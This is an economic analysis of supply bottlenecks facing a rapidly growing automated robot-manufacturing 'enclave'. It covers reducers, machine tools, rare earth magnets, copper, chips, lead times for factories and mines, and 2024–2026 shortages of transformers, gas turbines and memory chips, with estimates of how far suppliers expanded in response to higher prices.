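For quadrupeds, the middle range is the central estimate. Applying growth rates from past surges, mostly in wartime, instead gives 10 to 30 million humanoids. Counting parts and factories gives a lower range, which seems the better guide because the comparison with past surges cannot show which part would run short.

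Assembly looks manageable. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory floor space, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 people could build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 would run them.

However, the floor-space estimate relies on planned output. The American company Agility makes about 150 to 500 humanoids a year at its 70,000-square-foot plant and aims to make 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume 6,000. At 500 a year, making the same 10 million robots would take about 250 factories the size of the one in Texas, instead of 20. Car plants do achieve roughly the density that Denain and Rivière assume, so 20 factories is more believable for a mature industry, but that figure covers only the assembly halls, not the buildings and machines needed to make the reducers, motors and sensors.

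### Growth after the absorption date

Once the enclave buys all it can get of a part, its growth follows the same arithmetic as in the earlier gearbox example:

1 + growth of output = (1 + growth of supply) ÷ (1 − yearly cut in import content).

If reducer supply grows by 40 percent a year instead of the 5 percent assumed there, the same 20 percent yearly cut in import content lets output grow by 75 percent a year (1.40 ÷ 0.80 = 1.75). For output to keep doubling every year, engineers would have to cut import content by 30 percent a year, and for it to keep doubling every six months, by 65 percent a year.

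These rates are fast by past standards. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, the Japanese government worked with industry to use less, and Japan's total demand eventually fell 30 percent below its 2010 level, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements*. Even if that had taken only three years, demand would have fallen by 11 percent a year. The comparison is loose because total demand also depended on how much Japan manufactured.

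An enclave can also cut import content by making some parts itself. If it makes half of its own reducers, it can double its output with no growth in the outside supply of reducers. But it must then buy the machines to make them, which puts more pressure on the supply of machine tools.

### Inputs for the factories

A count of parts leaves out what new factories need. If output doubles every year, then for every robot built this year, somebody must also add enough factory capacity to build one more robot next year. If output doubles every six months, yearly output quadruples, and every robot built requires three units of new capacity. So

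input per robot = amount for the robot + (new capacity per robot built × amount per unit of new capacity).

A faster-growing enclave therefore uses more machine tools, concrete and cable per robot even if the robot's design stays the same.

The next table applies this to five broader inputs, with humanoid output doubling every year.

| Input | World output a year | For each robot | For each unit of new yearly capacity | Humanoids a year that would use it all | Doublings from 2025 output |
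|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | €76 billion | none | €5,000 | 15 million | 9.9 |
| Rare earth magnets | 310,000 tonnes | 3.6 kg | 0.4 kg | 78 million | 12.2 |
| Chips | $600 billion | $2,000 | $500 | 240 million | 13.9 |
| Refined copper | 29 million tonnes | 5 kg | 20 kg | 1.2 billion | 16.1 |
| Electricity | 30,000 TWh | 10,000 kWh | 5,000 kWh | 2 billion | 16.9 |

The world totals are for 2025, except those for chips and electricity, which are round figures for 2024. Most of the amounts per robot are order-of-magnitude guesses. The electricity per robot covers making one robot and running two for a year, because a stock that doubles every year is about twice the latest year's output. The table leaves out the data centers that might run the robots' AI, though these could need more chips and power than the robots.

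The magnet figures are better supported. Metalnomist's *Global Rare Earth Magnet Production Set to Surge* (2025) reports market participants' estimate that global production will reach 310,000 tonnes in 2025, up from 270,000 in 2023. Participants quoted in Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* expect 890,000 humanoids in 2030 to require about 3,200 tonnes of magnets, or 3.6 kilograms each.

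The car industry offers a rough guide to how many machine tools robot production would need. According to VDW's *Marktbericht 2025* (2026), the annual market report of the German machine tool builders' association, carmakers and their suppliers took about 23 percent of German machine tool output in 2025, down from almost half in 2017. If those shares hold worldwide, the machines last fifteen years, and the world makes 90 million vehicles a year, each unit of yearly car capacity needs €3,000 to €6,000 of machine tools. A humanoid contains far less metal than a car but many more precision joints, so €5,000 per unit of yearly capacity is a reasonable guess, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

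On these numbers, the enclave would need all of the world's machine tool output well before it needed all of any raw material. World output of machine tools has grown by only 2.4 percent a year since 2006, measured in euros at current prices. If output keeps growing at that rate, an enclave that doubles every year would need all of it after about ten years, roughly when it would also need all of the world's reducer output. The two limits are linked, because reducer supply must grow about thirtyfold over those ten years, and reducer makers would need machine tools to expand. An enclave that doubles every six months would need all the world's machine tool output after little more than four years.

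Every robot needs magnets, so a fixed supply of them caps how many robots the enclave can make each year, while a fixed supply of machine tools limits only how much capacity it can add. With €76 billion of machine tools a year, the enclave could add capacity for about 15 million robots each year, as long as old machines don't need replacing. Output would keep rising, but by the same amount each year instead of doubling.

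### Copper and magnets

Copper supply looks ample, but robot makers would have to take most of it from other buyers. In *Copper*, a US Geological Survey summary, Flanagan (2026) reports that 42 percent of the copper products used in the United States go into buildings. Some of those buyers could switch to plastic for water pipes and aluminium for power cables. If robot makers could get only a quarter of the world's copper, they would reach the limit two doublings earlier.

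Flanagan puts world refined copper output at 29 million tonnes, up from 27.6 million in 2024, while mine output stayed at 23 million. Metalnomist's *Global Refined Copper Surplus Expands as Smelter Output Outpaces Demand* (2026) gives a similar figure of 28.5 million tonnes, up 4.2 percent. Refiners can get some extra metal from scrap, but refined output cannot grow faster than mine output indefinitely. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that demand for copper, battery materials and rare earths has grown by close to 10 percent a year on average in recent years, compared with about 1 percent for base metals. Both rates are far below the 100 percent a year of an enclave that doubles annually.

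The rare earths in magnets are mined together with cerium and lanthanum, which are cheap and plentiful. A mine that produces more neodymium for magnets also produces more of these, and may not be able to sell them. The IEA concludes that the supply of any single rare earth does not adjust easily to its own price.

### How good are the figures?

Estimates differ even for current magnet production. IDTechEx, a market research firm, forecasts that production will exceed 300,000 tonnes a year by 2034, a level that Metalnomist's sources expected for 2025. A rough calculation supports the higher estimate of current production. According to the IEA, the world used 194,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2024, about half of it in magnets. Since these magnets are roughly 30 percent rare earth by weight, that would be enough for about 320,000 tonnes of them.

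Machine tool figures change too. In March 2026, VDW's *German machine tool industry leveling off* put China's 2025 output at about €30 billion. By June the figure was €27 billion. The choice of currency also matters, because world output fell 2.8 percent in euros but rose 1 percent in dollars. When demand doubles every year, these differences move an absorption date by a few months at most. A larger problem is that the €76 billion total covers everything from sheet-metal presses to gear grinders. If gear grinders are the scarce machine, the total is of very little use for estimating when they would run out, just as a shortage of gearboxes might not show up in figures for Binder's broad machinery industry.

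The ceilings are also not forecasts of robot production. Output could stay far below them if robots remain unable to do useful work. Even without a surge in demand, Denain and Rivière expect the supply of reducers by 2030 to exceed what the 890,000 humanoids in the Argus figures would need. Output could also rise far above today's ceilings, as it does in Denain and Rivière's range for 2030, because suppliers expand and engineers change designs.

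A commenter on the forum post *Once robots can do physical jobs* guesses that humanoid production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligent AI. The commenter thinks bottlenecks are less severe than people assume, because the rocket company SpaceX moved about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. That example shows that management matters a great deal, but a single company can grow quickly by taking a larger share of what suppliers already make, which a whole industry can't do. A billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need 6 billion reducers, about 2,000 times present output, unless better engineers found a way to build the joints without them.

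## Industry data on how long supply takes to expand

A reducer maker that wants to double its output has to decide that the new orders will last, obtain permits, put up a building and buy machines. Once the machines are running, customers test samples before they buy in volume, which manufacturers call qualification. Some steps can overlap, such as ordering grinding machines while builders pour the foundations, but the company can't send samples until the machines work.

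### How long Tesla's Shanghai plant took

Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory in China takes 6 to 9 months regardless of cost, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Their main example is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months. Binder, in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, says Tesla built the same plant in 168 days.

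The 168-day figure is the time it took to connect electricity to Tesla's Shanghai plant. *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Powers Up* (Zhang, 2019) reports that the power project took 168 working days from application to switch-on, about half the average for projects of that size. The subheading of Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) gives 168 days as the time "from permits to a finished plant", but the article itself describes the time to connect the electricity. At five working days a week, 168 working days are almost 34 weeks, or nearly eight months. The two figures are therefore about the same length, but they start and end at different events.

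Builders finished the first phase of Tesla's Shanghai plant in seven months, with the assembly lines to come next, according to Liao (2019) in *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase on Path to Finish Line*. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) reports that the plant was ready for production ten months after groundbreaking, though Tesla still needed a manufacturing licence. The plant officially went into operation after twelve months. Tesla's battery plant in the same district later took nine months, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025).

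Binder used the 168 days to support a best case of about six months, which is too short if it includes equipment. The error makes little difference to his growth rates. He reasons that builders spend money gradually during construction, so the average delay is about half the building time. A ten-month build would therefore have an average delay of about five months, and the growth rates in his summary already assume six months for structures.

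Companies can also refit an old plant instead of building a new one. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting a car factory in the United States takes 6 to 10 months, which saves more than a year. Ford converted its three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. An enclave could buy and refit factories too, as long as somebody can supply the new machines.

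### Times for other kinds of supply

Chip plants take longer because they hold so much equipment. A large one can have 2,000 machines in its clean room, with an average of fifty connections each. Semiconductor Digest reports figures from Exyte, an engineering company that builds such plants, for the time from permits and design until a plant can start processing wafers. A very large plant in Taiwan took about 20 months, while plants take 34 months in Europe and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to slow permits and to builders who don't work around the clock. Robots could work around the clock, but that wouldn't speed up permits.

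A chip plant reaches volume production long after its building is finished. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had completed its second Arizona plant by October 2026 and was installing machines, but it doesn't expect high-volume production until the third quarter of 2027. Elon Musk aims to produce a test chip at his planned Terafab project in May or June 2027 and to reach volume production in the second half of 2028, at least a year later, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Musk called that schedule very uncertain.

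The makers of chipmaking machines need time to expand as well. ASML, a Dutch company, is the largest supplier of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. It plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and another 30 percent in 2028 but expects to fall short of demand in both years, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). ASML broke ground on a large new site in September 2026 and expects to complete the first phase in 2029.

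| Supply | Usual time | Fastest case | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plants | 20 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe, 38 in the US | about 20 months | permits in the US, then installing and testing machines |
| Lithography machines | about 3 years for a new site | 30% more capacity in one year (planned) | the new site |
| Precision bearings, motors and magnets | 10–12 months in China, 2 years or more in the West (factories in general) | 9 months (Tesla's battery plant) | probably precision machines and qualification |
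| Machine tools | the same general figures | 9 months (Tesla's battery plant) | probably parts from other machine makers |
| Mines | 16 years from discovery, or 17.5 for copper | 6 years | permits |

The rows for bearings, motors, magnets and machine tools use times for factories in general, and the slowest steps listed in those rows are inferences. The general times may well be too short, because Denain and Rivière's main example is a car assembly plant, and a line that grinds gears or bearings to within micrometres probably takes longer to adjust and qualify.

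### Ordering capacity for eight times today's demand

Suppose demand for gearboxes doubles every year and a new plant takes three years. Demand will have doubled three times when the plant opens, so the maker must order enough capacity today for 2³ = 8 times today's demand. In general,

capacity needed at opening = today's demand × 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time).

A one-year plant brings the factor down to two. If demand doubles every six months, a three-year plant raises it to 64.

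Even a perfect forecast doesn't prevent an early shortage. If demand doubles every year, a maker with just enough capacity today can serve half of demand after one year and a quarter after two, because its new plant hasn't opened yet. If the maker builds for that growth and demand grows more slowly, it ends up with too much capacity. At 60 percent growth a year, demand would reach 4.1 times today's level after three years, and about half of the maker's new total capacity would stand idle. If demand doubled once and then stopped growing, three-quarters would be idle.

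The expansion is also very expensive for the company paying for it. The gearbox industry in the earlier example sells 100,000 units a year at $500 each. If a plant costs one dollar for every dollar of gearboxes it can make in a year, growing eightfold means adding capacity for 700,000 gearboxes a year at a cost of $350 million, which is seven years of the industry's current sales.

The problem is smaller but harder to notice while the enclave is a minor customer. Suppose the enclave buys 10 percent of all gearboxes and doubles its purchases every year, while other customers' purchases stay flat. Total sales grew by only about 5 percent last year. A maker that extended this trend for three years would order 17 percent more capacity, but it would need 70 percent more (90 + 10 × 8 = 170, compared with 100 today). To forecast demand correctly, the maker has to track the enclave's purchases separately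 from its other sales.

### Why suppliers hold back

TSMC looks beyond its own order book. According to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026), it sent teams to the United States to check cloud companies' progress on their data centers and whether those would have electricity. C.C. Wei, its chairman, said TSMC normally stops adding much capacity for a generation of chips after reaching its target. It made an exception for its 3-nanometre chips because demand was much higher than expected.

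Despite this caution, TSMC has nearly 20 chip and packaging plants in development, and it expects capacity for its newest generation, 2-nanometre chips, to more than double in 2027. That generation entered volume production only in late 2025, so it is growing from a low base. TSMC is also converting some 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, which adds 3-nanometre capacity but reduces 5-nanometre capacity.

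Suppliers have good reason to be careful about expanding. ASML must commit resources before it delivers a machine, and customers can change their plans in the meantime (Market Business News, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026). Trade restrictions may also change. The solar industry as a whole expanded too far, and in 2025 its factories could make twice what manufacturers shipped.

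A simple calculation shows how this affects the size of an order. Let a gearbox maker earn $100 a year on each unit of capacity it uses and lose $200 on each unit that stands idle. Adding a unit pays only if the chance of using it is above

200 ÷ (100 + 200) = 2/3.

A maker that is sure demand will double, but sees only an even chance of eightfold growth, should therefore build for less than eight times today's demand. If demand does grow eightfold, buyers will be short of gearboxes even though nobody has made a mistake. If the shortage raises the profit on each unit to $400, the larger plant needs only a one-third chance of eightfold growth to be worth building, so an even chance is enough. The enclave could get the larger plant built without a shortage by paying in advance, or by promising to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

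Guaranteed demand doesn't remove the other delays, though. American and European output of artillery shells was hardly growing before Russia invaded Ukraine. Denain and Rivière estimate that it then rose by about 70 percent a year, with governments paying for shells and wanting them urgently. That is far faster than gearbox output grows in ordinary times, but output still didn't double each year, even though shells are much simpler than robot joints.

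### When machine makers wait for one another

A gearbox maker needs grinding machines, and the company that builds those needs precision bearings. If both suppliers have spare capacity, the gearbox maker can open its plant in a year. If neither does, and each of the three companies takes a year to expand, the bearing maker has to expand first, then the machine builder, and the gearbox plant opens after three years. Ordering everything on the first day doesn't help much, because the machine builder can't make the grinding machines until it has the bearings.

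Bearing makers also need grinding machines, so the supply chain is circular. Machine builders can shorten the delay by sending their first machines to bearing makers instead of gearbox makers. This lowers gearbox output at first but raises it later. Binder's planner makes such choices automatically. Independent companies usually serve whoever ordered first or pays most, and they may not know which customer is delaying their own suppliers.

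Queues make the waits longer. Suppose a builder delivers 100 grinding machines a year and receives orders for 100 in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. After three years it has delivered 300 of the 700 machines ordered, and the next customer must wait four years. If the builder expands by 30 percent a year, as ASML plans to, it delivers 399 machines in those three years and the next customer waits about 1.3 years. The wait still grows every year if orders keep doubling.

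Long waits also make it harder for suppliers to judge demand from their orders. Some of ASML's customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030. A chipmaker might order this early because it is sure of its plans, or because it fears losing its place in the queue. ASML can't easily tell which, and a supplier that expands to meet orders placed out of fear may end up with unused capacity. Every new factory also has to wait for power equipment, which has been scarce since 2024.

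Manufacturers can get more output from machines they already have. ASML sells upgrades that raise the output of lithography machines in customers' plants, and it earned €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrades in the third quarter of 2026. Like running a gearbox plant at night, an upgrade helps sooner than a new site would, but customers can't repeat the same upgrade every year.

### Can money speed up chip supply?

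A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy would need, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that a larger chip sector can make up for long lead times.

In an economy that doubles every year, a chip plant with a three-year lead time must be ordered at eight times the size needed to meet demand on the day construction starts. If builders spent all the money on that first day, the economy would need eight times as much chip-plant capital relative to its size as it would with no delay. Suppose chip plants are 2 percent of all capital when there is no delay. They would rise to 16 percent of that original total, so the economy would need 14 percent more capital altogether, and growth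 would slow by about an eighth. Spreading the spending evenly over the three years lowers the factor from 8 to about 3.4, so growth slows less.

Binder's answer works for an economy that already has a large enough chip sector and knows how fast it will grow. The commenter replied that creating that sector would depend on whether much higher spending can make up for the difficulty of scaling up a very complex industry with long lead times. Chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. The commenter still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion overall, and Binder acknowledged that his model might have missed a chip shortage hidden inside a broader industry.

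ASML's figures favour the commenter's view of the next few years. Its gross margin reached a record 57.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 51.6 percent a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Wealthy customers want more machines than ASML can make, yet it plans to expand capacity by only 30 percent a year. That adds up to 69 percent over two years, whereas doubling every year would require 300 percent. This doesn't settle the longer-term question, because people build ASML's machines and its new site, and Binder's model starts after robots have taken over that work.

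Another commenter thought the problem might be confined to the most advanced chips, which require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. ASML sold 17 EUV machines that quarter, for about €240 million each. Makers of older kinds of chips could expand more easily. Many of the chips that control a robot's motors can be older kinds, but the data centers that run its AI need advanced ones.

How long the enclave can keep doubling therefore depends heavily on its starting share of advanced chips. If its chip use doubles every year while total output grows by 30 percent a year, it would reach the whole supply after 10.7 years from a starting share of 1 percent, or after 5.3 years from 10 percent. Both figures assume that chip output can keep growing as fast as ASML's planned capacity and that other buyers would give up all their chips, which AI companies are unlikely to do.

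### Falling ore grades and slow mines

Binder has looked at metals in more detail than chips. When an ore contains half as much copper, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. He therefore assumes that the capital needed per tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's grade. Smelting costs hardly change, because mills first concentrate the ore to a standard grade.

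Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would require mining roughly the same amount again. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent. Binder estimates the effect of further declines as follows, compared with today and assuming no improvement in technology.

| Size of the economy | Grade of the poorest copper ore mined | Capital per tonne of copper | Capital per tonne of nickel |
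|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times | under 4 times, possibly with seabed mining |

For iron, the increase is at most 1.4 times in an economy ten times as large. Since a fast-growing economy would use far more steel than copper, Binder finds that poorer metal ores lower his growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02. The copper estimates become unreliable near the bottom of the table because, in rock with less than about 0.1 percent copper, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

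These estimates cover how much equipment mines need, but give little indication of how soon a mine can open. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, finds an average of 16 years from discovery to production for 232 mines. The 203 already operating took an average of 14 years. The other 29 have completed feasibility studies but haven't opened, and their expected average is nearly 30 years, largely because of permits. Part of that gap arises because mines that got their permits quickly are already in the operating group.

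Copper takes somewhat longer, averaging 17.5 years according to S&P Global (2026). The International Copper Association Australia (2024) gives 24.1 years, based on an S&P study of 268 mines, so the average depends a good deal on which mines are sampled. An older S&P Global study of 127 mines of various metals found a range of 6 to 32 years.

Better machines wouldn't remove the longest delays. Rio Tinto's Resolution project in Arizona, which would mine copper a kilometre underground, may not start producing until the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the deposit was discovered. Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and lawsuits and paused federal permits have delayed the project. It received its final federal environmental approval in March 2026 but still needs state water and air permits. In Ecuador, the government revoked the Loma Larga gold project's environmental licence four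 months after granting it, after protests by Indigenous groups and farmers.

An enclave's first extra copper would therefore have to come from existing mines, scrap and known deposits. By the earlier count, if humanoid production doubled every year from its 2025 level, after about sixteen years it would need as much copper as the world now produces. A copper deposit discovered today would, on average, start producing a year or two after that.

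## Shortages of transformers, gas turbines and memory chips, 2024–2026

Since 2024, companies building AI data centers have ordered equipment faster than several older industries could make it. US data centers now draw up to about 24 gigawatts, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects 110 gigawatts in 2030, according to Balaraman's *Les compagnies d'électricité américaines se démènent pour s'approvisionner en matériel*. That forecast implies doubling about every two years, which is slower than the robot factory's growth in the earlier examples but is the closest existing case.

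### Transformers

Transformers raise or lower voltage, and no power station or data center can connect to the grid without them. The US shortage began before the AI boom, when demand recovered from the COVID-19 lockdowns faster than supply. Many large transformers were also wearing out. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* describes units in service well past their intended lifespans, with too few replacements.

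In 2020 and 2021, buyers waited about a year for some high-voltage transformers. By 2024 the average wait for generator step-up transformers, which connect power stations to the grid, was 143 weeks, and in early 2026 it passed 160. If the wait for these units was also about a year in 2020, more than four-fifths of the increase had happened by 2024. AI demand made the shortage worse but can't have started it, because data centers accounted for just under 2 percent of the US market for electrical equipment in 2020. Wood Mackenzie thinks their share could reach 40 percent if construction accelerates.

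Making a transformer takes three to six months, according to CNews's *Парадокс века* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. A buyer who waits 160 weeks therefore spends at least 134 of them in the queue.

National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* gives Wood Mackenzie's figures for the US market in 2025. Demand for power transformers, the large units used in power stations and substations, was 119 percent higher than in 2019, and prices were 77 percent higher. Supply fell about 30 percent short of demand. The industry couldn't keep up even though demand had taken more than five years to double, which is slow compared with the growth of an enclave.

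Hitachi, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and other makers have put hundreds of millions of dollars into new capacity since 2021. The analysts interviewed by the Financial Times still expect a deficit until at least 2030. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports a warning from Johns Hopkins University researchers that supply could fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030. That timing is hard to reconcile with a 30 percent deficit in 2025, so the two groups probably define a shortage differently.

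### Gas turbines

A gas turbine burns natural gas to drive a generator. GE Vernova, an American manufacturer, publishes how much gas equipment it has under contract. This total includes slot reservations, which are deposits that hold a future place on the production line. The figures come from GE Vernova (2025) and the company's later results, except those for the third quarter of 2026, which come from *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026).

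| End of quarter | Gas equipment under contract |
|---|---|
| Second quarter 2025 | 55 GW |
| Third quarter 2025 | 62 GW |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 83 GW |
| First quarter 2026 | 100 GW |
| Second quarter 2026 | 116 GW |
| Third quarter 2026 | 122 GW |

Contracts more than doubled in fifteen months, but output is growing much more slowly. GE Vernova (2026) planned to reach a rate of 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter of 2026 and did, shipping 5 gigawatts that quarter. It aims for 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises evenly between those targets, the factories will need until about the middle of 2031 to build the equipment already under contract.

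In July 2026 GE Vernova was taking gas turbine reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Three months later it was selling slots for 2032. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects the price per kilowatt on 2026 orders to be about 50 percent higher than on 2025 orders. Some of that rise comes from a shift in orders toward smaller turbines based on jet engines.

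GE Vernova's new business may have peaked. Its total under contract grew by only 6 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 16 to 21 in each of the previous three. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, reports that Strazik told investors orders and reservations had slowed, while Ehsan quotes him calling demand strong. Both can be true, because the company signed contracts for 11 gigawatts that quarter and shipped only 5. dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026) reports that GE Vernova expects to end the year with at least 130 gigawatts under contract.

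About 20 percent of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers are buying for data centers, and the other 80 percent are utilities and other traditional buyers. AI's share of demand is probably higher than 20 percent, since a utility may want a turbine because a data center is moving into its area. Demand also comes from the many countries that are rebuilding their energy systems. dpa's *4,1 Milliarden* (2026) attributes the high prices that Siemens Energy gets for turbines and grid equipment to both this rebuilding and AI. Siemens Energy's order backlog has reached €164 billion, almost four times its yearly revenue.

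### Memory chips

AI is the main cause of the memory shortage. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The three big makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have moved production to HBM, which has the highest profit margins, so they make less of the ordinary memory (DRAM) used in phones and computers.

In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, said the supply of wafers, the silicon discs on which companies print chips, was more than 20 percent short of demand. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that combined prices of DRAM and solid-state drives would rise 130 percent by the end of 2026.

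Little new capacity will open before 2028. SK Hynix plans to finish a $13 billion HBM packaging and testing plant at the end of 2027. Samsung expects its next DRAM plant to be running by 2028, and Micron doesn't expect the first output from its new HBM plant in Hiroshima before 2028. Chey said it would take at least four to five years to secure more wafers.

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in August 2026 that the memory chip shortage would last until the end of 2030, according to 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). The company repeated the warning in October. It was also signing customers to long-term contracts, and buyers who expect years of scarcity are more likely to sign, so the forecast deserves some skepticism. Investors seem less convinced, as SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since mid-year, partly because of fears that AI companies would spend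 less.

### Who went without

Makers of cheap electronics were least able to pay more. Gartner expected personal computer shipments to fall 10.4 percent in 2026 and smartphone shipments to fall 8.4 percent. It also expected computer prices to rise 17 percent, with the cheapest models affected most, and consumers to keep their computers 20 percent longer.

These falls are small next to a 130 percent rise in the price of memory. If computer makers put as much memory in each machine as before, they cut their memory purchases by about 0.13 percent for each 1 percent rise in price (ln 0.896 ÷ ln 2.3 ≈ −0.13). The true response is probably larger, because manufacturers can fit less memory in each machine and because the average price over the year rose by less than the year-end price. Memory buyers have still given up a much smaller share of their purchases than the other customers in the earlier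 gearbox example, who gave up half, which let the enclave keep doubling for another year and a half.

Utilities have also lost out to data centers. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Newsweek that utilities have to outbid well-funded developers who can pay extra for speed, and that the cost ends up on household bills. Long contracts help large utilities more than small ones, which don't order enough to get good terms. Investor-owned utilities increased their total investment by 49 percent between 2020 and 2025, but transformer prices rose by more than that, so some of the extra money bought no extra equipment.

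Even the richest buyers didn't get everything they wanted. SynMax, a data company, estimated that about 40 percent of the new US data centers due in 2026 could open late. More than a dozen industry executives told the Financial Times that a lack of power or electrical equipment could be the reason. A robot enclave with plenty of money could likewise finish its factory halls and still lack the transformers it needs to run them.

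### How much more the suppliers produced

A rough supply elasticity for each good follows from

elasticity = ln(new output ÷ old output) ÷ ln(new price ÷ old price),

which matches the formula for gearbox prices used earlier.

Demand for power transformers in 2025 was 2.19 times its 2019 level, and suppliers met about 70 percent of it. Assuming suppliers met all demand in 2019, supply grew to about 1.53 times its 2019 level (2.19 × 0.70).

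The gas turbine figures are GE Vernova's planned output. The only firm number for memory is a price forecast, so the calculation assumes that memory output grows by 10 to 30 percent in 2026. A larger rise is unlikely without new plants.

| Good | Period of response | Price | Output | Rough elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers, US | 6 years | +77% | +53% | 0.75 |
| Gas turbines, GE Vernova | 2 years | +50% | +20% (planned) | 0.45 |
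| Gas turbines, GE Vernova | 4 years | +50% | +50% (planned) | 1.0 |
| Memory chips | 1 year | +130% (forecast) | +10–30% (assumed) | 0.1–0.3 |

Any of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. US consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2019 and 2025, and adjusting for that inflation makes the transformer elasticity about 1.25. But some of the extra supply may have been imports that other countries would otherwise have bought, in which case world output responded less. The turbine figures are probably too high, because GE Vernova would have built some of its new capacity even at the old prices. The memory figure is probably too high as well, because chipmakers fit more memory on each wafer every year regardless of price.

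The response was larger where producers had longer to react, as expected if new capacity takes years to build. An enclave that doubles every year can't wait four years for its suppliers, so the one-year figure matters most. At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling output within a year would take a 32-fold price rise (2^(1 ÷ 0.2)). The exact figure isn't reliable, but it means that money alone would not double memory output in a year.

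The earlier calculations for the robot factory used a supply elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.2, the factory would have to cut its import content by more at every doubling. The required cut would rise from 41 to 47 percent if the demand elasticity for its robots were 2, and from 29 to 44 percent if it could sell any number of robots at a fixed price.

These cuts apply to a buyer that takes nearly all of the supply. A smaller buyer can also get what others give up, so it faces a higher elasticity:

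elasticity facing the buyer = [s + (1 − w) × d] ÷ w.

Here s is the price elasticity of total supply, w is the buyer's share of total supply, and d is the percentage by which other customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The results below use s = 0.2 and the computer makers' d of 0.13.

| Buyer's share of supply | Elasticity facing the buyer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 |
| 30% | 1.0 |
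| 60% | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.2 |

A buyer with 10 percent of the supply can double its purchases by paying about 24 percent more per unit if the elasticity stays at 3.2. The elasticity will fall somewhat, because the buyer's share grows as it buys. An enclave could therefore double its purchases several times with small price increases and then face a very large increase at the next doubling, even if its suppliers' behavior doesn't change. This may be roughly what happened to AI companies in the memory market.

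### Why the makers expanded slowly

SK Hynix had the money to build much more. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion), about 80 percent of its revenue. It planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in all of 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025 but only about half of that one quarter's profit. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, adds that the company planned to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from one-off gains on an investment.

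Past slumps are a likely reason for this restraint. Memory makers have repeatedly gone from shortage to glut, and a new plant that opens in a glut loses money for years. Kwak says demand will fall slowly or level off in the next downturn, because memory for AI is no longer a plain commodity, but he might build faster if he fully believed this. The Bank of Korea has estimated that South Korean exports could be as much as $100 billion below earlier forecasts if the big American technology companies cut their spending.

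Turbine makers face a similar risk, since their customers want machines now but will not receive them until the 2030s. Siemens Energy's revenue grew by 15.5 percent in its last financial year, but its workforce grew by only about 5 percent. Its chief executive, Christian Bruch, said the company wanted to grow steadily to avoid having to restructure later. GE Vernova's expansion also looks cautious. Its plan to raise output by half in four years would be modest even if it received no new orders until 2030.

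Transformer makers would struggle to expand quickly however much demand they expected. Transformer cores need a special electrical steel that only a few companies worldwide make, and Cleveland-Cliffs is the only one in the United States. Skilled workers are also scarce.

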